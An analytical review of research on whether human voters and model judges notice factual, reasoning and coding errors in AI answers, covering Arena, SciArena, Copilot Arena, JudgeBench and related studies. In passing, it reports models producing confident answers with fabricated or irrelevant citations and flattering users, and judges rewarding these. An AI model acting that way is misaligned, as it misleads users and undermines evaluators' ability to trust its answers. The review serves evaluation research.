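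Even a perfect adjustment for style would not correct for errors that voters miss. In the earlier example of two models, the better model would lead by 70 points if voters noticed every error. If they notice 30% of errors, style control can recover a lead of at most 21 points.

Style control also treats all users as if they shared the same average taste. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without the table, and 46% dislike emoji. Users agree much more about length, with only 9% preferring the shorter answer.

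### Citations and correct attribution

Models that search the web can cite their sources, which gives voters a way to check a claim and also a reason to trust it without checking. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on such models in spring 2025 through a separate section of Arena's site. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, which suggests that the votes weren't random.

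Voters favoured answers that were longer (coefficient 0.334) and had more citations. Their preference for length was less than half as strong for simple factual questions (0.156).

Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

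Voters in this sample therefore rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as sound ones. Some of the irrelevant sources were on a related subject or nearly supported the claim, so a voter would have had to open the page and read it carefully to notice the problem. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits that voters rewarded.

A more controlled comparison in the same study suggests that voters also respond to the information itself. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary chat section with and without web search, and removed the citations from the search version's answers. The two versions did about equally well over 544 votes, with 143 for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual questions, however, voters preferred the version that could search, even though nothing on the screen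 showed that it had searched. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.012), but the researchers looked at several types of question, which makes one such result less surprising.

Researchers judging answers about scientific literature behaved differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected its first round of votes from 102 researchers, who had all published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. For each question, the site found up to 30 relevant passages and abstracts and gave the same material to both models, which wrote answers with citations. The final collection contains 20,832 votes. When a second expert judged a sample of 400 comparisons, they agreed with the first 82% of the time.

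The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | See above |

SciArena's voters rewarded correct attribution and penalised bad attribution, but the number of citations hardly affected their votes. The coefficient for answer length was also well below the 0.25 to 0.33 found on Arena's chat, image and search sections. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their data are less biased by length and more reliable.

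Expertise is an obvious explanation, but the sites differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the negative coefficient could come partly from contradictions. They also removed headings, bold text and bullet points from every answer. Adjusting for formatting on Arena only lowered the length coefficient from 0.267 to 0.249, so this probably isn't the main reason for the smaller length effect. But long answers are harder to read as plain text, which may have made voters like them less. People who ask about the literature in their own field may also read more carefully than people who want a restaurant recommendation.

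General education doesn't seem to stop voters from favouring longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes collected during ordinary conversations on the company's chat service, where 89% of users had a college degree and more than half had an advanced or professional one. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%; some of the remaining votes were ties. These are raw win rates, so they can't be compared directly with SciArena's coefficient, but they show a strong preference for length.

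The same users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests users may see a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work. Adjusting for loading time, length and formatting together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

In August 2025, Arena reported that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it made ratings without style control the default on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. A style coefficient estimated from one group of voters and one kind of question may therefore give the wrong correction for other voters or questions.

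## Whether people notice errors in facts, reasoning and code

People who care a lot about accuracy can still miss errors, and the estimates from Arena votes don't distinguish errors that voters missed from errors they noticed but forgave. To measure detection separately, researchers have to ask people whether an answer contains an error, then compare their replies with the results of a careful check.

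### Factual errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as false claims, repetition or a refusal to answer. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest came from the datasets that supplied the prompts.

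Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. The second group's answers suggest that factual errors were harder to notice, though raters may also have minded them less. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the workers in that group agreed with one another at 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. Unlike a refusal, a false date isn't apparent until somebody looks it up.

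A second experiment tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. One was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, like someone who knows the subject well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 new answers. Changing the tone might also change how often a model is wrong, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

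The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. A voter with the same bias who wanted the more accurate of two versions of a model would tend to pick the wrong one.

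In the other experimental condition, where answers were written in complex, technical language, the researchers found fewer factual errors, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed.

Asking people about errors doesn't completely separate what they notice from what they like. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. An off-topic answer can be true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in the off-topic answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. More assertive answers tended to be rated higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

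One weakness of the study is that the researchers whose careful checks served as the standard of truth had also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The error rates are also out of date, because the models are from 2023. The effect of tone is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on the readers, and a reader who doesn't know the subject has little else to judge by.

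More recently, Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings of model answers, had specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience judge two answers to a question about how to "repair" dopamine receptors. One answer had numbered sections, a summary table and a citation after every claim. Its citations linked to real pages on PubMed, an index of medical research, but the papers were unrelated to the claims. The specialists said the answer also recommended things that would make the problem worse.

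A patient could have discovered the false citations by opening the links, but recognising the harmful advice took training. Surge AI asserts that a quick reader would always choose the wrong answer, but it gives no ratings of the two answers by laypeople. The example therefore shows what specialists can find, but not how often other people miss these errors.

### One false step in a long argument

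A wrong final answer is often easier to detect than a wrong step, because a reader may be able to test the answer without following the argument. In the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a model might write that 500 of the numbers are multiples of 2 and 200 are multiples of 5, so 1,000 − 500 − 200 = 300 remain.

The argument subtracts multiples of 10 twice, because they belong to both groups. Both counts and the subtraction itself are correct, so someone who checks the argument line by line may find nothing wrong. It takes only a few seconds to test the answer without following the argument. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, only 1, 3, 7 and 9 qualify, and the pattern repeats every ten numbers, so the total must be 400.

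Now suppose the model reaches 400 by a bad argument, which assumes that you can always multiply the shares. Half of all numbers aren't multiples of 2 and four-fifths aren't multiples of 5, so the count is half of four-fifths of 1,000, or 400. The method happens to work for 2 and 5, so checking the final answer wouldn't reveal the problem, but it fails for many other pairs. For 4 and 6, it gives 625 instead of the correct 667.

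Even people who are looking for errors have trouble with arguments like this. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents solutions and arguments with annotators' comments on the mistakes in them. In one set of arguments about Python programs, usually only one of the two annotators identified a flaw. When the researchers used that annotator's comments as the standard, the other annotator and the language models did exceptionally badly at grading the errors.

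That result partly follows from the method, since an annotator who found no flaw is bound to do badly when compared with one who did. The researchers also suspect that their grading becomes ambiguous when flawed reasoning ends in the right answer. Two competent people may disagree about whether an unjustified step is a mistake or a gap in the explanation. Either way, one reader's verdict on such an argument is weak evidence about its quality.

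In an invented example, a voter has time to check five randomly chosen steps of a 20-step argument that contains one false step. The voter has a 25% chance of reaching the false step. The table shows that chance multiplied by the chance of recognising the step as false once reached, which depends on expertise.

| Voter | Steps checked | Chance of recognising the false step once reached | Detection rate |
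|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in a hurry | 5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Expert in a hurry | 5 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Novice with enough time | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Expert with enough time | 20 | 90% | 90% |

With these numbers, a patient novice finds the error more than twice as often as a hurried expert. Real voters don't choose at random which steps to read. An expert may know where mistakes usually occur, which would narrow the gap, but would still miss an error in a step they didn't read.

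Careful checking also produces false alarms. If a reader wrongly doubts 5% of sound steps, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that they will doubt at least one step of a correct 20-step argument. A voter who reads both answers thoroughly may therefore have doubts about each.

Seeing two answers side by side makes some errors easier to notice. If one answer reaches 300 and the other 400, the voter knows at least one is wrong and can look for the step where their reasoning diverges. If both reach 400, nothing prompts the voter to check the reasoning. Voters who compare answers side by side should therefore be better at noticing wrong conclusions than bad reasoning.

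### Programmers who read the wrong answer

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, measured whether people noticed errors in answers and which answers the same people preferred. Twelve programmers judged 56 pairs of answers to programming questions. One answer in each pair came from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and the other from a person on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

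The participants missed incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of cases and ChatGPT's in 35%, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The participants probably cared about accuracy, since ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. All of them copied code from at least one answer into their own programming software to test it, and seven searched the web for terms they didn't know. But they often missed errors when checking required running code or reading long documentation.

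Seven participants said that a logical, thorough and readable explanation had persuaded them that a wrong answer was right. That fits Hosking and colleagues' findings on assertive writing. Kabir and colleagues separately compared 2,000 pairs of answers and found that ChatGPT used more words associated with analysis and confidence than people did, and fewer words warning of risks.

Six of the 12 participants blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between knowing a topic and missing errors in it. With so few people, they would probably have detected only a strong relation, so this is poor evidence that expertise doesn't matter. The professional translators described earlier ranked translations very differently from crowdworkers, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

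The 77% figure doesn't show that errors made an answer more attractive. If about three-quarters of the ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, people who ignored correctness would have produced the same figure. The average ratings suggest the opposite, since participants rated human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's, at 4.41 against 3.21. As a group they favoured the better source, even though individuals missed many errors.

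Participants judged the other 61% of wrong answers to be wrong, but they may not have found the mistake in every case. The detection rate is 61% if they called an answer wrong only when they had found a mistake, but about 21% if they tossed a coin whenever they hadn't. In the earlier example of two models that are right on 90% and 70% of prompts, these rates would give the better model a lead of 42 or 15 rating points respectively, instead of 70, provided style favoured neither.

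Participants also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so some of their preferences may reflect trust or distrust of AI. Arena's voters, by contrast, know that both answers come from models.

These results are specific to GPT-3.5, which included incorrect information in 52% of its answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions. Some of its mistakes were obvious enough for an attentive programmer to catch by reading. Kabir and colleagues mention a loop that was supposed to run while a number was both less than 0 and greater than 10, which is impossible.

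Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so votes depend more on whether people notice the subtle ones. People could therefore miss fewer errors in total but a larger share of the errors models make. The 39% figure from 2023 is not enough to tell whether this has happened.

### When voters can run the code

To judge code by reading it, a voter has to work out what each line would do. Running the program lets the voter see much of this directly. Even someone who couldn't find the faulty line can see that a button does nothing.

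*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site where a visitor asks for a program and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs and displays the results at the same time, so a faster model gains no advantage. Visitors can click through the two programs, edit the code and ask for changes before they vote.

Over five months in 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The ratings use 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code had run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

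Two programmers with more than five years' experience then judged 470 of these comparisons again. They had up to ten minutes for each and had to run all the code. One agreed with the original votes 80% of the time and the other 86%, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%).

This is encouraging for voting on programs, but the voters weren't a random sample of the public. They included ordinary visitors and 15 recruited volunteers with programming experience, who received detailed guidelines. Many of the tasks also suited judgement by eye, with web design making up 36% of the requests and games 16%. Problem solving, where a wrong result can look just like a right one, made up 23%.

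People can also agree about code and be wrong, because running a program shows only how it handles the inputs they try. The flawed function from the earlier example works for the list 1, 2, 3 but not for 3, 1, 3. A voter and two experts who all tried only the first list would agree that it worked.

In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, voters on the site used the running program for 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% of sessions lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough time to notice that a page is broken, but probably not to find a crash on the third level of a game.

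Zhuo and colleagues also asked 15 models to predict the human verdict (first answer, second answer or tie), once from the conversation and code alone and once with the program's screenshots or text output as well. Thirteen of the 15 predicted the votes better with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. The best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 59% to 66% overall and from 56% to 77% on diagrams. The other two models, both versions of InternVL3, got worse, one falling from 57% to 47%.

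The improvement shows that seeing programs run changes which one looks better. It doesn't prove that the new judgements are more accurate, because the people whose votes the judges were predicting had seen the same output. If those people chose the prettier web page, a judge that saw the page would predict their choice better.

The site's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 with Arena's coding category and 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs by running tests. The comparisons covered at most ten models, too few to establish that the difference is real. Still, the higher correlation with Arena is consistent with voters responding to much that unit tests don't measure, such as how a page looks and how easy it is to use.

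### Votes cast in the middle of work

A programmer writing a real program knows what the code should do, which ought to make errors easier to spot. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes in that setting through an extension for a popular code editor. As the programmer types, the extension shows suggestions from two models, one above the other. The programmer presses one key to insert the top suggestion or another to insert the bottom one, and the choice counts as a vote.

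Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on code suggestions from ten models. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is long enough to read a few lines but hardly long enough to run them. A vote does not change if the code later fails.

The resulting ranking barely correlated with those from three coding benchmarks (0.10, −0.10 and −0.15), but its correlation with Arena's coding category was 0.62. Chi and colleagues think this suggests that human feedback captures aspects of performance that benchmarks miss. But the same pattern could arise if voters on both sites overlook the same errors. With so few models, the true correlation with any of the benchmarks could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

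The type of task probably explains part of the difference. Benchmarks commonly set self-contained problems like those in competitions and job interviews, whereas programmers often need a few lines that fit between existing ones. Chat models were initially poor at writing such lines, mostly because they repeated surrounding code or got the format wrong. Chi and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate on a test of this skill from 7% to 49% by giving it better instructions. A model that is good at programming can therefore lose these votes, and voters are right to reject its misplaced code.

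Researchers have to follow a task to completion to find out whether the suggestions people accept help them. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) gave 243 participants, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and each of the others used one of seven models through either automatic suggestions or a chat window. Hidden tests checked whether the finished programs worked.

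The researchers measured preference by how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat. Participants also rated the model's helpfulness afterwards. The table compares three pairs of models, each with one for suggestions and one for chat. Participants without a model averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied | Helpfulness out of 10 |
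|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama 34B saved programmers time, yet they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it the least helpful. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with programmers' performance, but one model is weak evidence for that. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. Neither CodeLlama 34B's time saving over having no model nor the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models was statistically significant.

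Participants had reasons to dislike CodeLlama 34B that had little to do with hidden errors. Of those who used and commented on its suggestions, 54% complained that it lacked context, for example that it wrote in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the others. People can quickly reject irrelevant suggestions and still benefit from the occasional good one.

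How often programmers kept the code they accepted matched the time savings better than how often they accepted suggestions. The researchers checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B survived more often than code from CodeLlama 7B. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly displayed and then delete it, so acceptance reflects a first impression that they may reverse within a minute.

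Benchmark scores predicted time savings only roughly, but better than preferences did. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and its users finished tasks 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o brought no significant further gain over GPT-3.5.

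These models are now obsolete, and an experienced programmer could finish each task in under 20 minutes. Current models can complete much longer tasks on their own. A person who receives a whole working project instead of a few lines has far more code to check, so accepting it within seconds would be even weaker evidence that it is correct.

### Surge AI's audit of Arena votes

Surge AI gives the highest estimate of how often Arena's voters are wrong. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, and it says that voters skim for two seconds and then click their favourite.

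In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly said they differ. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who followed the winning answer would have had far too much batter. In another example, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Voters could catch the first error by calculating the pans' areas, but they would have to remember the film or look it up to catch the second.

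A third example is harder to classify. A visitor asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer gave a confident plan with made-up figures for real companies, while the losing one explained that a ten-million-fold return was impossible. The voter may have believed the plan, or may have asked the question for fun and enjoyed the plan despite knowing it was absurd. In the second case, the vote would reflect taste rather than a missed error.

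Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes, who judged them again or how it treated ties, and the meaning of the 52% disagreement rate depends on all three. If it used only votes that picked a winner, and always picked a winner itself, random votes would disagree with its judgements 50% of the time, so the actual votes would predict those judgements no better than chance.

A disagreement rate of 52% would be clearly better than chance if both sides could also choose a tie or reject both answers. Two people who picked each of the four options as often as voters did in Fradkin and colleagues' Arena data, but without reading the answers, would disagree about 71% of the time. On Han and Kim's scale, which corrects for chance, a 52% disagreement rate would then score about 0.27, close to the scores of two of their model judges when compared with Arena's voters.

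Other checks have found more agreement. Experts who reviewed votes on Arena's search section agreed with 68% of them, leaving out ties, and those who reviewed votes on SciArena and BigCodeArena agreed with 80% or more. These results make it unlikely that people's votes are generally no better than chance, but they don't refute Surge AI's figure for ordinary chat, because the sites attract different people and questions. Surge AI gives no measurements for its claim about two seconds, and even the quick decisions in Copilot Arena typically took seven seconds.

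Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result. It runs a rival leaderboard, Antidote, where specialists judge answers to questions from their own work, often already knowing the outcome. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, public benchmarks help Surge AI sell research, data or evaluation products. Arena also has a commercial interest in defending its votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

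Arena partly agrees with its critics on this point, acknowledging that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is factually correct because checking claims by hand is slow. It has added an optional ranking for its text and search sections that combines votes with a separate measure of factuality. The combined score can move an inaccurate but popular model down the list, but users need to see the two parts separately to know how many errors voters missed.

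## Whether model judges reward correct answers

A model judge can read a long answer in seconds and isn't subject to boredom, so it might catch errors that Arena's voters miss. When a judge rewards a wrong answer, it may have detected the error but given it little weight, in which case better instructions could help. If it didn't detect the error, instructions to give accuracy more weight won't change its verdict.

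### When errors cost less than a change of tone

Feuer and colleagues planted errors in answers to see how heavily a judge would penalise them. They took the Arena-Hard answers of a small Llama 3 model, the best performer in their tests, and changed one important fact in each. For example, if an answer said that a condition always held, they changed it to say that it never did.

They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite every answer in three other ways, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. One version was as short as possible, one was repetitive, and one had an obnoxious, sarcastic tone. GPT-4o mini then judged all the versions.

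| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score, so a model with a win rate of 50% would fall to 43.5% with the planted errors, 18.5% with compressed answers and 2% with sarcastic ones.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that model judges penalize major factual errors fairly lightly. The comparison with sarcasm exaggerates the problem, because the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer and the planted error only one fact. Most people would also reject a sneering answer even if it were true, and compression can remove explanation that a reader needs. Still, 13% is a small penalty for an important error. The experiment altered one model's answers on one test and used a cheap judge from 2024, GPT-4o mini. It can't show whether the judge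 failed to detect the errors or detected them but penalized them lightly.

In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers came from a set of models, mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over the four judges.

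| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Style correlated almost perfectly with the overall score for every judge, but that doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. Each judge gave all its ratings together, so it may have chosen a favourite first and then rated that answer's style more highly, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found extra factual errors in answers that were off topic. Correctness also correlates strongly with the overall score, but where the two criteria ranked models differently, the overall ranking followed style.

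### What a judge sees and what it values

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate the two failures. They had 21 model judges choose the better of two answers and, in separate queries, say which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or factual accuracy. They showed each of 50,013 pairs of answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million queries about the qualities alone.

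When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus". It suggests that judges often detect the same differences between answers but weight them differently.

When judges picked different winners, they agreed much less about correctness than about harmfulness. They agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Judges who disagree about the winner therefore often disagree about the facts too, and different priorities can't explain that factual disagreement.

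Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality, by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's overall verdicts from its verdicts on individual qualities. Some judges gave correctness surprisingly little weight. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more to following instructions.

The researchers then replaced each judge's weights with ones fitted to each dataset's own labels, which came from people's preferences, other models' preferences or benchmark results. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. This closed about a sixth of the gap to full agreement, which suggests that bad weighting isn't the main problem. However, part of the remaining gap may be noise in the labels, and a simple weighted sum can't capture every way of combining qualities.

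Other tests show that model judges give too much weight to surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a model rewrote an answer to agree effusively with the user, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery, so that both answers in the pair were model rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

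These judges also chose vague answers to scientific questions more often than people did. A vague statement such as "exercise supports health" can hardly be wrong, so a model can avoid errors by making only vague statements, and these judges would reward it.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces 1,800 pairs of creative texts. Both texts in each pair are grammatical and factually accurate, but people preferred one for its originality, style or emotional effect. Fourteen model judges picked the preferred text only 53.9% of the time on average. Four reward models, which are trained on preference data to score answers, picked it 52.7% of the time. By contrast, reward models reach about 95% on an older test with objective errors. The researchers infer that preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors.

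The low scores show that these models' preferences don't match the annotators' taste in fiction, but that doesn't mean the models are good at finding errors, since the errors in the older test may be easy to spot. The exact average for the reward models is also doubtful, because two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake.

### Judging answers to hard questions

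A direct test of whether model judges can detect correct answers needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be right and the other wrong, with little difference in style. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built 350 such pairs from existing benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each.

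GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can't pick the right one by recognising a better model's style. Tan and colleagues also removed answers that were marked wrong only because of their format. A judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
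|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |
| Best reward model tested | 60% | 66% | 84% | 50% | 64% |

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50% and describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than guessing. That baseline is a little too high, because a judge that guessed at random each time would pick the right answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

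GPT-4o's 57% is therefore consistent with different detection rates, depending on how it guessed when it couldn't tell which answer was wrong. If it made the same guess in both orders, it detected about 13% of the errors. If it guessed at random each time, it detected 42%, and if it always chose the answer shown first, 57%. For o3-mini at high effort, the same assumptions give 62%, 74% and 81%.

Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect them and their chance level is 50%. The best reward model scored 64%, which implies that it detected about 29% of errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Tan and colleagues describe as comparable, has the same overall score, but for Sonnet that score implies a detection rate of at least 29% and possibly as high as 64%.

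Extra thinking helped judges most on questions they could answer by reasoning, and less on questions that required knowing a fact. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, o3-mini gained 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but only 5 on knowledge.

These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models can solve far harder problems, so they would probably do better on these pairs. A demanding test for them would use wrong answers from a current model. Tan and colleagues' method can produce such answers from any benchmark with known solutions.

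Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 65% and 64%. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems, perhaps because it is easier to spot a mistake in someone else's working than to avoid making one. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, and it could not run the programs.

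### When the judge can't answer the question

Similar averages don't show that a judge misjudges answers to the same questions it can't solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked this question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 from six language models.

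Three annotators then marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part was wrong. The same professionals marked the answers to the finance questions. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six language models also served as judges. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the annotators when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, with and without a reference answer to check against. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means complete agreement.

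| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly itself. Those questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as longer calculations. But a human-written reference answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that the judges mainly lacked the right answer. It also shows that the judges marked wrong answers down once they could identify them.

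Some judging prompts, including Arena-Hard's, tell the judge to write its own answer first. In these results, giving a judge its own answer helped when the judge could solve the question. But a judge that compares other answers with its own wrong answer can reward the same mistake. On questions GPT-4o couldn't solve, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was given its own answer, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

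Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference. They used questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and had judges grade one answer at a time. Average agreement was 0.69 when the reference was a human-written solution and 0.61 when it was GPT-4o's correct answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with the solution to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a solution that the researchers had altered to make it wrong.

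An evaluator can save time by having experts check a model's solutions instead of writing their own, but skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of the 40 answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

A model judge can be systematically harsh even with a sound reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of two of the researchers, who used the official solutions and the relevant laws. The grades matched on 88.3% of answers. The model passed only 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones, often for not being specific enough. GPT-4o scored 62% under the model's grading and 72% under the researchers'. Agreement can be much worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades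 on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the human examiners'.

More recent judges also disagree with careful readers about truthfulness in everyday requests. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, checking facts where needed and spending an average of 12 minutes on each pair. The paper tested twelve model judges against the annotators' verdicts, using a score that weights the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) equally. On truthfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% and GPT-5 scored 49%, while always calling a tie would score 28%.

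Accuracy alone makes the judges look better than they are. Across the annotators' five criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, but always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 66% of the time. The annotators found no difference in truthfulness in 72% of pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from judges finding small errors that people missed.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

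Having experts check every answer is expensive, so an evaluator may have a model judge grade thousands of answers and experts check a small sample. The sample is necessary because high agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that the judge's scores are right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer without reading it gives the right verdict 90% of the time but detects no errors.

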